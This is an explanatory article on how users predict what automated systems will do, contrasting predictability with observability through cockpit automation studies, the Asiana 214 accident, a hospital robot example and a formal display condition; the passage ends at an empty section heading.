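# Predictability of Autonomous Systems: How Users Anticipate What a Machine Will Do Next

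## What is predictability, and how does it differ from observability?

In human factors, the study of how people use equipment, predictability is how well a user can foresee a system's future actions, intentions and states. A car that changes lanes by itself is predictable if its driver can tell, early enough to respond, that it is about to move left. Observability is how well a user can see what a system is doing now and how far it has progressed, such as whether the car is keeping to its lane or has begun to cross the line. Much of the early work on both ideas focused on airliner cockpits in the 1980s and 1990s, when computers had taken over much of the flying. Designers of robots, driver-assistance systems and AI agents have since adopted the two terms, but they do not all distinguish them in the same way.

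### A car that changes lanes by itself

Suppose the car is on a highway at a speed the driver has chosen. It comes up behind a slower truck, and its cameras and radar detect that the next lane is clear, so it flashes its indicator and moves over. The driver keeps her eyes on the road and can take the wheel at any time.

The glossary in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines automation as a device that performs functions without continuous input from an operator. Ordinary cruise control fits this definition. An autonomous system can also respond to situations that its designers did not explicitly program or anticipate, and it may do so for all or part of a task. The lane-changing car falls somewhere in between, because its engineers wrote a rule for passing slower traffic but did not script its response to this particular truck and gap. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering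 Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), a manual from the US research organisation MITRE, uses the two terms interchangeably. The distinction matters for prediction, however, because the more a system's actions depend on circumstances, the less a user can rely on a fixed list of what it does.

Most such systems have modes. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, define a mode as an operational state with a given set of behaviours, goals and priorities. In one mode the car might only hold its speed and leave the steering to the driver; in another it might also steer and change lanes. Tapping the indicator stalk flashes a lamp in the first mode and orders a lane change in the second, so a driver who has lost track of the mode will eventually get the wrong response. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from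 Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a NASA-funded report on cockpit automation, stress that such mode errors require both a user who has lost track of the configuration and a device that responds differently to the same input depending on the configuration.

The driver has a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves. Under the definition the National Academies adopt, from a 1985 paper by Rouse and Morris, people use a mental model to describe a system, explain what it is doing, and predict what it will do. The driver's model may be as simple as "it passes trucks when the lane is clear." If the software also avoids passing shortly before an exit, her model lacks that condition, and she will wait for a lane change that does not come.

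Mica Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness has three levels: perceiving the elements in one's surroundings, comprehending their meaning, and projecting their status into the near future. The driver perceives the truck and a green arrow on the dashboard. She comprehends that the car is closing on the truck and has found a gap. She projects that the car will be in the left lane in a few seconds. Each level can fail separately. She might see the arrow but take it for a reminder to look in the mirror, or read it correctly but not know whether the car will change lanes at once or wait for a van to pass. Observability mostly supports perception and comprehension, while predictability supports projection.

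### Three questions from the cockpit

In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener (1989) studied Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines for three years. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how its automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage the flight. Later writers credit this study as the source of a short list of questions pilots ask about their automation. Woods and Sarter extended the list to eight items, including what the automation is doing now, what it will do next, how the crew got into this mode and why the automation did what it did. Several other items are complaints; one is that changes can creep in unless the pilot keeps staring at the system. Three questions have become standard: what is the system doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next?

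How often pilots ask these questions is unclear. FlightGlobal, the aviation trade publication, reports that "what's it doing now?" became the most frequent remark between pilots once glass cockpits arrived, but it presents this as aircrew folklore, which it probably is. Woods and Sarter paraphrase what people told them and give no counts. They had other reasons to take the questions seriously, including surveys, reported incidents and simulator studies of crews using the automation.

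A question about what the system is doing concerns observability, and a question about what it will do next concerns predictability. Questions about why it is doing something are harder to place. Suppose a self-driving car is moving left. If it is passing a truck, it will presumably move back afterwards; if the route forks ahead, it will stay left. The driver sees the same motion in both cases, so she needs to know the reason to predict what comes next. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), a paper on robots as teammates, takes a similar view. It discusses a 2007 field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen in which a science team working with a robot in a desert repeatedly faced the question of why the robot had made certain decisions, and it classes this as a problem of predicting the robot's behaviour.

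When users cannot answer these questions, they may experience an automation surprise, in which a system does something they did not expect or fails to do what they expected. In Woods and Sarter's account, the trouble starts well before the surprise, when a wrong input, or a mode change that the system makes without a direct command, creates a mismatch between what the crew thinks the automation will do and what it will do. Crews generally discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behavior rather than from their displays, such as when it flies past the point where it should have begun to descend or through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then there may be too little time to recover.

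They conclude that the risk is greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction while users' mental models have gaps and feedback about present and future behaviour is weak. They add that such breakdowns occur only occasionally in everyday operation and mostly without serious consequences, which they credit largely to the skill of the crews.

### From joint activity to Coactive Design

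The pilots' questions are those of a supervisor, but by the 1990s researchers were also describing the machine as a teammate. Woods and Sarter, for instance, treat people and automation as a single team and look for ways to make the automation more of a team player. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued that many systems that combine people and machines work only because the people make up for uncommunicative machines. They wanted designers to build in observability and directability from the beginning. Directability is how easily a user can redirect, stop or constrain a system.

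Two years later, Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues listed ten challenges for automation in joint activity, meaning work in which several parties coordinate an extended set of actions. They made mutual predictability one of four separate requirements for joint activity, along with an agreement to work together, mutual directability, and common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share. Predictability is required because, when one party's work depends on another's, neither can plan its actions without a fair idea of what the other will do.

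People who have worked together for years can anticipate one another because they know each other's habits. Organisations with high turnover write procedures so that near-strangers can anticipate one another too. A driver can predict a car in roughly the same two ways, by learning how it behaves on the road or by looking up its rules in the manual.

The requirement runs in both directions. A lane-changing car has to anticipate its driver as well, for instance whether she is about to brake. Klein and colleagues also wanted machine agents to make their targets, intentions and upcoming actions obvious, and the purpose of this was to make their actions predictable enough for others to work with. Observability is thus a means, and predictability one of the ends it serves. (They noted too that making agents more adaptable might make them less predictable.)

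Johnson and colleagues turned these ideas into a design method based on interdependence, the set of complementary relationships that parties rely on to manage dependencies in joint activity. Some dependencies are hard, meaning the activity cannot go ahead unless someone meets them, and others are soft, such as a warning or a progress report that makes the work go better. Meeting one dependency can also create another. In their example, a blind person relies on a dog for guidance, which creates a new need to control where the dog goes. Similarly, a driver who hands lane changes to a car now needs to know when it will steer.

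For each relationship they choose to support, designers using the method determine how much observability, predictability and directability it needs. Directability is separate from the other two. A driver can foresee that the car will pull out but have no way to stop it except by wrenching the wheel. Woods and Sarter describe the same problem for users who can see a machine's reasoning but cannot direct it. These users may know exactly what is wrong with the machine's solution, but all they can do about it is take over manually.

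In Coactive Design, predictability may come from prior agreements between the parties, elaborate formal models, or simple interface elements that users learn in training. For simplicity, Johnson and colleagues also use the word to cover what roboticists call legibility, which is how quickly an observer can infer a machine's goal from the first part of its movement. Too much information can be as big a problem as too little, so designers should aim to provide enough for the relationship in question, rather than as much as possible. For the car, that might mean showing an arrow and a countdown, but not a map of every path the software considered.

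They illustrate the method with their results from the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a disaster-recovery robotics competition with three tasks and twenty-six teams from eight countries. They consider the contest an excellent test of rival approaches to human-machine design. But it compared whole systems, so we can't tell from a team's score how much predictability contributed.

### Where authors draw the line

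The definitions differ most in what they do with the future.

| Authors | Observability | Predictability |
|---|---|---|
| Woods and Sarter | The mental work a user needs to extract meaning from available data, including data on how the system's activities may evolve | No separate term |
| Christoffersen and Woods | Users see what automated agents are doing and what they will do next | No separate term |
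| Johnson and colleagues | A party lets others see its status and what it knows of the team, task and environment | Others can reasonably rely on a party's actions when they consider their own |
| McDermott and colleagues | Users see what the automated partner is doing relative to task progress, and how it arrives at its advice | Users can discern the partner's future intentions, states and activities, and the situation to which current trends lead |
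| Jalaeian and colleagues | No single rule; separate rules cover modes, explanations and misalignment | Displays enable users to reasonably predict the system's future actions and how they change over time |

Christoffersen and Woods define observability most broadly. They add that users should see the machine's activities relative to the state of the process, so when the dashboard announces a lane change, it would also have to show the driver how that change relates to the truck ahead and the van behind.

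McDermott and colleagues do not consistently distinguish predictability from observability. They call predictability a forward-looking extension of observability in their overview, but a subset of it in their chapter on requirements, which would mean that observability already includes it. The requirements also overlap. Under observability, the system must provide information about its intentions, how its activities may evolve, and its projections of future states with their uncertainty. Under predictability, it must again provide information about its states, actions and intentions, this time in a form salient enough to draw attention. Their checklists for interviewers also list the automation's goals under both properties.

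A developer who follows the guide could write the same requirement twice, listing the display of the next lane change under both predictability and observability. This may be acceptable, since the guide warns that its requirements are deliberately general, that each project has to tailor them, and that some may contradict others because no single system needs them all. The guide still works as a checklist despite the overlap, but it does not settle how the two properties relate.

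Jalaeian and colleagues separate predictability from observability more firmly. One of their fourteen design heuristics covers only predictable behaviour, while others cover the current mode, explanations of how the system reaches its decisions, and cases where its model of the world is wrong. They give predictability its own heuristic because users who cannot predict a system can only react to it, and in fast work they may have no time to recover from a surprise.

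The heuristics come from a review of 120 articles and two rounds of comment. Eight practitioners tried a first version on five designs, and then thirteen others each applied a revised version to two technologies. Their comments were used to improve the rules and the wording. The paper does not establish whether designers who follow a separate rule on predictability produce systems that people predict better, and it acknowledges that the heuristics still need empirical evaluation.

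The broader term "transparency" is often used for the whole field. In *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, a review of research on human-robot interaction, Alonso and de la Puente (2018) report that one of its most common meanings is observability and predictability together, which covers all three of the pilots' questions. They also found narrower uses. Christopher Miller, for example, treats transparency as essentially the opposite of unpredictability. In work on exoskeletons, a "transparent" device is one that follows the wearer's movements without noticeable resistance, which has nothing to do with whether the user can predict it. A well-known model by Chen and colleagues sorts transparent interfaces into three levels that mirror perception, comprehension and projection. Anyone comparing studies of "transparency" therefore has to check which of these the experimenters varied.

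Whether observability includes the machine's future behaviour affects how studies measure it, even if the definition is partly a matter of taste. A simulator study might freeze the drive just before a lane change and ask the driver what the car is doing and what it will do in the next five seconds. If observability includes the future, both answers go into one score, and a new dashboard that improved the first answer but worsened the second could appear to make no difference. The definition also affects which remedy designers choose. A driver who does not know which mode the car is in needs a clearer display of its current state, while one who knows the mode but cannot say when the car will pull out may need a display of the planned manoeuvre, a simpler rule, or an hour of practice.

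Christoffersen and Woods include the future in observability, which is an advantage when writing specifications. If observability covered only the present, a designer could satisfy it with a lamp that shows lane changing is on. Woods and Sarter had roughly this kind of display in mind when they complained that cockpit feedback captured only the current configuration. They wanted it to show what should happen next, and when. For sorting evidence, it works better to use observability for the present and predictability for the future, because researchers can then find that a system has one but lacks the other.

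### What the user is predicting

A prediction can concern the machine or the world around it. The driver may want to know whether the car will pull out or stay behind the truck, and also whether there will be a motorcycle in the next lane in ten seconds. McDermott and colleagues put both under predictability. Their definition includes the partner's future intentions and activities, as well as the future situation if current trajectories continue. They add that the machine should anticipate changes in the situation to help the user project future states, which makes it a forecasting tool. Their example of an interview remark that belongs under "predictability" comes from a study of military planning and is a question about what the enemy will use, and where, given the terrain and the weather. A planning system may well help answer that question, but the question isn't about what the system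 itself will do.

Skill at one sort of prediction does not guarantee skill at the other. A driver can know that the car will pull out as soon as its sensors detect a clear lane, yet misjudge the speed of the motorcycle. Another driver can predict traffic well without knowing how the car will respond to it.

Jalaeian and colleagues explain how the two sorts of prediction depend on each other. In their account, a user anticipating an automated system has to work out its current inputs and outputs, the inputs it is likely to receive next, how it will compute an output from them, and possibly how the system itself is changing over time. For the lane change, the user has to predict that a gap will open, that the cameras will detect it, and that the software will then apply its passing rule. The gap depends on traffic, so predicting the car's action always requires predicting the traffic. The car's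 move then changes the traffic, because the van behind has to brake.

Endsley's third level, projection, is broader than predictability because it covers all of the driver's surroundings, of which the car is only one part. A driver who scores well when an experimenter asks what will happen next may simply be good at predicting traffic, so the experimenter has to ask specifically about the car to find out whether she can predict it.

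How far ahead people need to predict also varies widely. McDermott and colleagues have interviewers ask operators whether they are predicting minutes, hours, days or weeks ahead. A driver needs only seconds of warning before a lane change, but she might want fifteen minutes' notice that the car won't be able to handle upcoming roadworks. A display that works well for short-range warnings may be useless for longer-range ones.

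### Consistent behaviour and foreseeable behaviour

In McDermott and colleagues' list of requirements, a predictable system behaves as its operator expects. Consistency, or always doing the same thing in the same circumstances, falls under a separate requirement, dependability, which also requires the system to be effective.

A machine can behave consistently and still be unpredictable to someone who doesn't know its rules. Suppose an automated car never starts a lane change while its wipers run at full speed. An engineer who knows this rule can easily predict that the car will stay behind a truck in a storm, but a new owner may think something is broken. Once the owner reads about the rule, the car's behaviour becomes predictable to them too, even though its software hasn't changed.

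Woods and Sarter recorded how designers responded to evidence that crews and automation had failed to coordinate. One reply was that the system had "performed as designed". Another was that it was effective in general and logical to the people who built it, and that some others just did not understand it. Both replies may have been true, but neither answers the complaint, because the designers were defending the system's consistency and the pilots had trouble foreseeing what it would do. The same report gives one reason a consistent system can be hard to predict in practice. Training staff described teaching crews a certain number of basic modes and leaving them to learn the rest in service, so a mode that behaved identically on every flight could still surprise a pilot who met it for the first time.

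Foreseeable behaviour need not be consistent either. A car might decide when to pass using traffic data that the driver never sees, so its choices appear to vary from day to day. If the dashboard announces each lane change five seconds ahead, she can foresee every one, even though she could not state the rule behind them. She can do this only while the display works.

A system can be predictable and still perform badly. If a car brakes sharply under the same bridge every morning, its driver will expect it after a week, but the behaviour is still ineffective. She is nonetheless better off being able to foresee it. McDermott and colleagues ask designers to make faults predictable, arguing that users who know where a system fails can judge how far to trust it.

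The requirement that a system match the operator's expectations under all circumstances looks hard to meet as written. One driver may expect a car to pass a truck before the exit, while another expects the same car to hold back. Whatever the car does, it will surprise one of them. The requirement only makes sense if it specifies a group of users and how much training they have.

### Four cases

If observability concerns the present and predictability the future, the two can come apart, and the car can be in any of four conditions.

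In the best case, the dashboard shows the vehicles the car has detected, marks the gap it has selected and counts down to the lane change. The driver has owned the car for months and knows that it passes slow trucks. She checks her mirror before the wheel moves, and cancels the lane change if she dislikes the gap. She can also compare the display with her memory of how the car has behaved. If the countdown starts somewhere the car has never changed lanes before, she has a reason to look more carefully at the road.

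A car can be observable without being predictable. If the same driver rents a car whose display shows the present well but has no countdown, she can see that lane changing is on, that the car is in the middle lane and that it has detected the truck. She could correctly answer any question about the car's current state. But she does not know how slow a vehicle has to be before this car will pass it, so she cannot predict when it will change lanes. Jalaeian and colleagues want displays to give this kind of information about modes, by conveying the conditions under which the system will switch from one to another. Christoffersen and Woods would not call the rental car observable, since its driver cannot see what it will do next. That is fair, but it overlooks how well the display already shows the present.

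A machine can also be predictable without being observable, a case that is easier to overlook. Suppose a commuter's car has passed the same slow trucks on the same hill every morning for a year. One day the dashboard screen is dead, but she still knows what the car will do. She is predicting from memory, which works as long as nothing relevant has changed. Jalaeian and colleagues mention an autonomous vehicle with mud on its sensors, whose perception system may mistake a clear road for one full of obstacles. If the commuter's car had muddy sensors, her prediction would be wrong, and she could not find out beforehand because the screen is dead.

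A real example comes from aviation, where automation can compensate silently when ice or engine trouble makes the lift on the two wings unequal. Woods and Sarter report that crews can stay unaware of the problem until the automation nears the limit of what it can correct. Until then the aircraft flies much as they expect, but they may then have to take over late and unprepared. For a while, the aircraft is predictable but unobservable, as the commuter's car is on an ordinary morning. This would be impossible if predictability were strictly a subset of observability, as it is in one of McDermott and colleagues' two formulations.

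The last car is neither predictable nor observable. The driver sets off the morning after a software update that changed the rules for passing, and the dashboard shows her only her speed. All three of Woods and Sarter's conditions hold: the car acts without an immediately preceding instruction, her mental model is out of date, and she gets almost no feedback. She finds out about the lane change when the car is already crossing the line. Alonso and de la Puente expect highly autonomous systems to tend towards low predictability and low observability, because a user who does little of the work may see less of its progress and be less sure of what comes next. At low autonomy, the user knows how the task is going because she is doing most of it, but her workload is heavier. This is a general expectation drawn from a literature review, and a well-designed display could offset the effect.

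## What must users know about a system to foresee its next action?

To predict what a system will do next, a user needs to know its goals, the actions it can take, and the conditions under which it will stop, fail or hand the task back to a person. The user also needs to know the current situation, because the same goal leads to different actions in different circumstances.

### A robot with five possible next actions

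Suppose a wheeled robot in a hospital is carrying soup from the kitchen to a ward one floor up. It has paused in a hallway, and a nurse pushing a bed wants to know which way it will go. She can imagine it taking the lift, climbing the stairs, driving up the ramp, going back to the kitchen for another tray, or returning to its charging station.

If a user knows that a robot's goal is to get soup upstairs, she can rule out the kitchen and the charger as destinations. If she also knows that its wheels can't climb stairs, that leaves the lift and the ramp. The robot can drive up ramps, but its makers programmed it to stop if it tilts more than four degrees with liquid on board, and this ramp is steeper than that. If she knows this too, she can expect the robot to take the lift.

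Information theory measures how much a user has learned by how far her uncertainty falls. If *n* actions are equally likely, her uncertainty is log₂ *n* bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

| What the nurse knows | Actions left | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the robot | Lift, stairs, ramp, kitchen, charger | 2.32 bits |
| Its goal | Lift, stairs, ramp | 1.58 bits |
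| Its goal and abilities | Lift, ramp | 1 bit |
| Its goal, abilities and limits | Lift | 0 bits |

The limit removes the most uncertainty here, but that is partly because it comes last. If the nurse had learned about the wheels first, she would have gone from five actions to four, a reduction of only 0.32 bits instead of 0.58. The actions may also not be equally likely. If she has seen the robot choose the lift over the ramp nine times out of ten, her uncertainty between the two is about 0.47 bits before she hears of any tilt limit. (The general formula is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each action.)

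She can have zero uncertainty and still be wrong. A nurse who wrongly believes that the robot can't call the lift, and doesn't know about the tilt limit, will be just as certain that it is about to take the ramp. Her list may also be incomplete. If the lift is out of order, the robot will stay where it is and call a porter, which is not one of the five actions on the list. Someone who has only seen the robot work normally might not think of this, which is a reason to learn what a system does at its limits as well as where they are.

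### Three ways to make a system predictable

*Identifying Requirements for Effective Human-Automation Teamwork* (Joe, O'Hara and colleagues, 2014) reviews research on teams of people and machines for use in nuclear power plants. It reports three ways to make an agent more predictable from Sycara and Lewis, who worked on adding software agents to human teams. Designers can consistently pair simple, observable actions with inputs, give users access to the causes and rules that govern the agent's behaviour, and tell users about the agent's purpose, capability and reliability.

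The hospital could do all three. The robot could flash a blue light every time it calls the lift, which would help even a visitor who had seen it only a few times. It could also show the tilt rule on its screen for anyone who wonders why it avoids the ramp. And the hospital could tell its nurses that the robot delivers meals, can use lifts and gentle ramps, and gets stuck about once a week.

Joe and colleagues also cite O'Hara and Higgins's principle that personnel should understand an automated system's goals, abilities and limitations and be able to predict its actions in various contexts. O'Hara and Higgins expect this understanding to come largely from training and experience, with displays reinforcing it. They add that keeping the automation simple will help.

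McDermott and colleagues cite O'Hara and Higgins as the source of their MITRE requirement, but they make the system itself responsible for communicating its goals, abilities and limitations so that people can predict its actions. The system must also communicate which actions it can and cannot accomplish toward a goal, and alert the operator when its abilities do not match the task. A plant with a sparse display and a very well-trained crew might satisfy O'Hara and Higgins, but it would fail the MITRE requirement.

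Neither document tests whether people who know these three things predict better than people who don't. Support for the list comes from reasoning, as in the robot example, and from studies of users who lacked some of this knowledge.

### Predicting from goals, rules and past behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several strategies for predicting what a thing will do, most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that it will work as designed. This is how people predict that an alarm clock will ring at the hour they set, even if they have no idea what is inside it. (Dennett's physical stance, which predicts from the laws of physics, is seldom practical for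 users.)

The nurse who reasons that the robot is trying to deliver soup is taking the intentional stance, and a technician who knows the rule "if the tilt exceeds four degrees, stop" is taking the design stance. Neither has to believe that the robot has a mind.

Predicting from goals takes little knowledge, and it works in situations the user has never seen. One of Dennett's examples was a chess computer whose program was so complex that even its designers might predict its move better by looking for the best one than by tracing the code. But this approach fails when the system does something that doesn't serve its apparent goal. Predicting from known rules is more exact and covers both foolish and sensible behaviour. However, the user has to know all the relevant rules and how they interact, and assume that nothing is broken.

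Users can predict a system from its past behaviour without a theory of its goals or a list of its rules, as the commuter with the dead dashboard screen did with her car. This works only while conditions stay the same. It is also weakest for predicting what a system does at its limits, because when a system rarely reaches them, users have few chances to see what it does there.

Dennett's intentional stance requires the predictor to consider beliefs as well as desires, but the list of goals, abilities and limits has no obvious place for beliefs. A machine's equivalent is what it has detected or received as input, which may be wrong, as with the car whose sensors were muddy. Mauro includes input in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, which describes a research project on cockpits. He argues that pilots must know how the automation obtains information, what it controls, and what targets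 it is trying to achieve, but don't need to know the intricacies of the engineering.

### Putting oneself in the machine's place

An easy way to predict what someone will do is to ask what one would do in their position. This often works between people because they notice similar things and share much common sense. People tend to treat machines the same way. Lee and Seppelt report in their handbook chapter, *Human Factors in Automation Design*, that people respond socially to technology much as they respond to one another, and Joe and colleagues start from a similar finding.

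The method fails where the machine differs from its user. Joe and colleagues list several differences, drawing on work by Pritchett and others. Human teammates keep trying to perform well in unfamiliar circumstances, whereas automation generally can't operate outside the conditions it was built for. People also anticipate what their teammates need to know and choose a suitable moment to interrupt, which automation does poorly. Automation also has no sense of responsibility. If the lift broke, a nurse carrying the soup would take the stairs or ask a colleague for help before the soup went cold. If she predicts the robot by imagining herself in its place, she will expect it to be more resourceful than it is.

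People can also expect too little of a machine. *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*, a chapter on software agents, describes a young girl in a room where a computer controls the lights. When the lights went out, she checked whether her father had done it. He hadn't, but she still assumed he was in control and told him to make the computer do it again. He replied that it would in a few minutes. She believed that people, not computers, initiate actions, so she could not have predicted that the computer would turn off the lights on its own.

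Users can also make the subtler mistake of assuming that the machine has the information they have. Pilots can easily make this mistake because they hear instructions from air traffic control that the flight computer never receives.

### What surprised airline pilots

*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), a NASA report, provides the best evidence on gaps in users' knowledge. It examines how pilots used the flight management system, a computer that can fly a programmed route. Pilots type the route into a keyboard unit with many pages of data. They can also dial targets for speed, heading and altitude into a separate panel, and these interact with the targets in the programmed route.

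A survey sent to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline got 135 replies. About two-thirds of those who replied agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 percent agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand. That second figure was 54 percent among pilots who were new to computerised cockpits and 11 percent among a much smaller group who had flown one before. Only 15 percent of the pilots replied, and those who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, so these figures are a poor guide to pilots in general.

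Sarter and Woods grouped the incidents that pilots described by theme, but many also fit the division into goals, abilities and limits. The mode that controls the aircraft's vertical path drew the most complaints. In 25 reports, pilots indicated that they couldn't picture the path the computer had calculated, so they sometimes couldn't anticipate or understand what it did. In nine others, the aircraft didn't start its descent at the point where it should have.

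In one such case, the crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They did so without changing the cruise altitude in the computer. When they reached the displayed descent point, the aircraft stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots while they tried to find out why it was not descending. Once they started the descent, the computer descended at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its path, which triggered an air traffic control alert and took the aircraft to its maximum speed. The computer was still using 31,000 feet as the cruise altitude, whereas a human copilot who had heard the controller would have known that the plan had changed.

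Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Most often, the automation was holding a chosen rate of climb or descent when the airspeed left its permitted range, and it switched to a different mode to protect the aircraft. The switch could change that rate dramatically. A pilot who knew only that the automation was holding the chosen rate would have predicted its behavior correctly only until the switch.

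Fewer reports were about abilities. Fourteen were about features that pilots rarely used and said they didn't consider critically important. Three were about partial failures, after which pilots couldn't tell which subsystems were still available.

The largest category, with 54 reports, was rejected data entries. The airline used three slightly different versions of the software, and a format that worked in one might not work in another. A pilot who knew one version well could therefore still be wrong about whether the next aircraft would accept an entry.

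In the second study, Sarter, who knew the system well, watched ten crews during fifteen simulator sessions as they trained to fly the 737-300. In the early sessions, the crews struggled with basics, such as entering data in the right format. In the later ones, their errors and questions mostly showed that they did not understand how the parts of the system worked together. One kind of failure, which psychologists call inert knowledge, is particularly relevant to prediction. A pilot could describe what the automatic throttles do during takeoff but have difficulty applying that knowledge to an aborted takeoff.

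For the third study, Sarter and Woods put twenty experienced pilots through a simulated flight of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. They included tasks and questions to test what the pilots knew and whether they could apply it. For example, they asked pilots during a climb what would happen if the pilots chose an excessive rate, and during a descent what would happen if the automatic throttles failed. In another task, pilots had to fly outward along a line from a radio beacon. The computer only flies towards points, so the pilots first had to create one further along the line. The pilots could make the system work in standard situations, but the study revealed various hidden problems that could affect them in unusual situations when time was short.

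The findings of these studies are consistent even though their methods differed, which is reassuring. But Sarter and Woods did not compare pilots who were given the missing knowledge with pilots who weren't, so we can't say how many of the surprises it would have prevented. They also blame weak feedback, as they do in their later report, because it makes pilots rely more on mental models that may be wrong.

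Lee and Seppelt describe a way to find such gaps before they cause trouble. An analyst draws one diagram of the states a system can enter and another of the states its user thinks it can enter. Where the system can enter a state missing from the user's diagram, the analyst can expect the user to be surprised. They apply this method to adaptive cruise control, which holds a car's speed or its distance from the vehicle ahead. The system stops doing this when the driver presses the brake, but it also stops by itself if it would have to brake harder than 0.2 g (a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity) or if the car drops below about 20 miles per hour. A driver who thinks that only her own actions can switch it off will expect it to keep slowing the car in a traffic jam.

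### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2014) published its investigation of the accident as *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall*.

The captain who was flying had thousands of flight hours but was still training on the 777, with an instructor beside him. The aircraft was too high on its approach, so he selected a mode called flight level change to descend faster. In this mode, the automation flies the aircraft up or down to the altitude set on the panel. The crew had set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, and they were already below that, so the aircraft began to climb. The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

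This put the automatic throttle into a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not control airspeed. Although the cockpit display showed the word HOLD, the captain expected the throttle to add power if the aircraft became too slow. The 777 does have a function that does this in many situations, but it does not work in HOLD. The speed fell from the intended 137 knots to little more than 100. The crew tried to abandon the landing when they were less than 100 feet up, which was too late.

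The captain knew the throttle's usual goal and its abilities, but not the limit that applied. The display showed him which mode the throttle was in, but to predict that the speed would keep falling, he also had to know how the throttle behaved in that mode.

The investigators also found that none of the pilots noticed the change to HOLD, although it was displayed, so even perfect knowledge of the mode might not have helped. The Board's probable cause included the pilots' mismanagement of the descent, poor monitoring of the airspeed, which was also displayed, and delay in abandoning the approach. The contributing factors included the complexity of the automation and inadequate descriptions of it in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training.

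### How far training can make up for a display

Users often need more training for automated systems than for the manual ones they replace, but organisations may provide less. Lee and Seppelt explain that automation tends to remove simple physical tasks and leave complex mental ones that look easy. They cite a US Coast Guard exam for radar operators in which 75 percent of the questions tested skills that newer equipment had automated. Interpreting the automation and applying the rules of navigation had become more important, but the exam underrepresented both.

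The content of the training matters as well as the amount. The courses that Sarter and Woods observed taught "recipes" for particular tasks, which pilots learned fairly quickly and which worked in standard situations. Sarter and Woods recommend adding an overview of how the system fits together, plus further training after pilots start flying the aircraft. The researchers doubt that ordinary experience will fill the gaps. Pilots have little time to explore on the job, and they can usually work around whatever they don't understand, so they may lose the incentive to learn more. They may also overestimate what they know, especially if the display rarely shows them that they are wrong.

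Even a perfectly trained pilot would need a display. In Mauro's account, knowledge of the automation is only a framework, and the pilot must still find current information, attend to it, interpret it and combine it with what he already knows. He can learn in training that the automatic throttle doesn't control airspeed in HOLD, because that is true on every flight, but he needs a display to know that the throttle went into HOLD ten seconds ago.

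However, a display can replace some training. If the Asiana display had read "speed not controlled" instead of HOLD, the captain would have needed less knowledge to understand it, though he would still have had to look. A screen doesn't have room to spell out every consequence of every mode, but formal methods can help designers work out how much it must show. Keeping automation simple, as O'Hara and Higgins advise, avoids some of this trade-off, since a throttle that protected airspeed in every mode would leave one less exception to teach or display. After the Asiana accident, the Board recommended better training on the throttle's modes and asked regulators to review how the 777's automation controls airspeed.

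Organizations also can't train everyone who needs to predict what a system will do. An airline can send its pilots back to the simulator every year, and a hospital can give its nurses an hour with a new robot. But the hospital can't train a visitor who meets the robot in a corridor and has to decide whether to step aside.

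## When does a display carry enough information for prediction?

A display carries enough information for prediction if any two machine states that look the same to the user still look the same after any given event. States must also look different whenever the user needs to treat them differently. Designers can check both requirements on paper before building the display or training pilots to read it.

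### States, events and labels

A state is a complete configuration of the machine, and an event is anything that can move it from one state to another, such as a button press or an aircraft nearing a certain altitude. The display labels each state. Many states usually share a label, because a machine has far more states than anyone could follow. Heymann and Degani's *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces* points out that no interface describes its machine completely. It looks for the smallest description that still lets the user operate the machine correctly.

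Let *h*(*s*) be the label of state *s*, and *T*(*s*, *e*) the state that follows *s* when event *e* happens. The display condition applies to any two states *p* and *q*, and to every event *e* that can happen in both:

if *h*(*p*) = *h*(*q*), then *h*(*T*(*p*, *e*)) = *h*(*T*(*q*, *e*)).

A blank screen passes this test. It gives every state the same label, so the user can always predict correctly that it will stay blank. To rule this out, the designer must list the differences that matter for the task. If a pilot must know whether the aircraft is climbing or level, no label may cover both a climbing state and a level one. Heymann and Degani use the term "specification classes" for the groups of states that the user must tell apart. A screen that showed every internal state would also pass if the same event in the same state always had the same result, but it would show more information than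 anyone could follow.

The display condition describes a single event, but it extends to any sequence of events. Suppose *p* and *q* start with the same label, and the same events *e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ happen in both cases. If the labels match after *k* events, the condition guarantees that they still match after event *k* + 1. By induction, they match after every event up to *e*ₙ. This makes the condition practical to check, because a designer can test single events instead of every possible sequence.

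A user can predict a machine without seeing all of its internal state if the hidden details never affect which label it displays later. She needs only the current label, the events, and the rules for which label follows which. Suppose a lamp contains a chip that counts every press of its switch for the warranty. The lamp has thousands of internal states, but each press turns it on if it was off and off if it was on, so its owner can ignore the count. If the maker programs the lamp to stay dark after 50,000 presses, the owner needs to know the count too. The lamp is dark after both its tenth press and its 50,000th, but the next press lights it only in the first case.

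If a display doesn't carry enough information for prediction, a user may still predict correctly from memory, for example by keeping a tally of button presses. This works only while the tally is accurate, and keeping it accurate is harder when the machine changes state without user input.

### An autopilot in a climb

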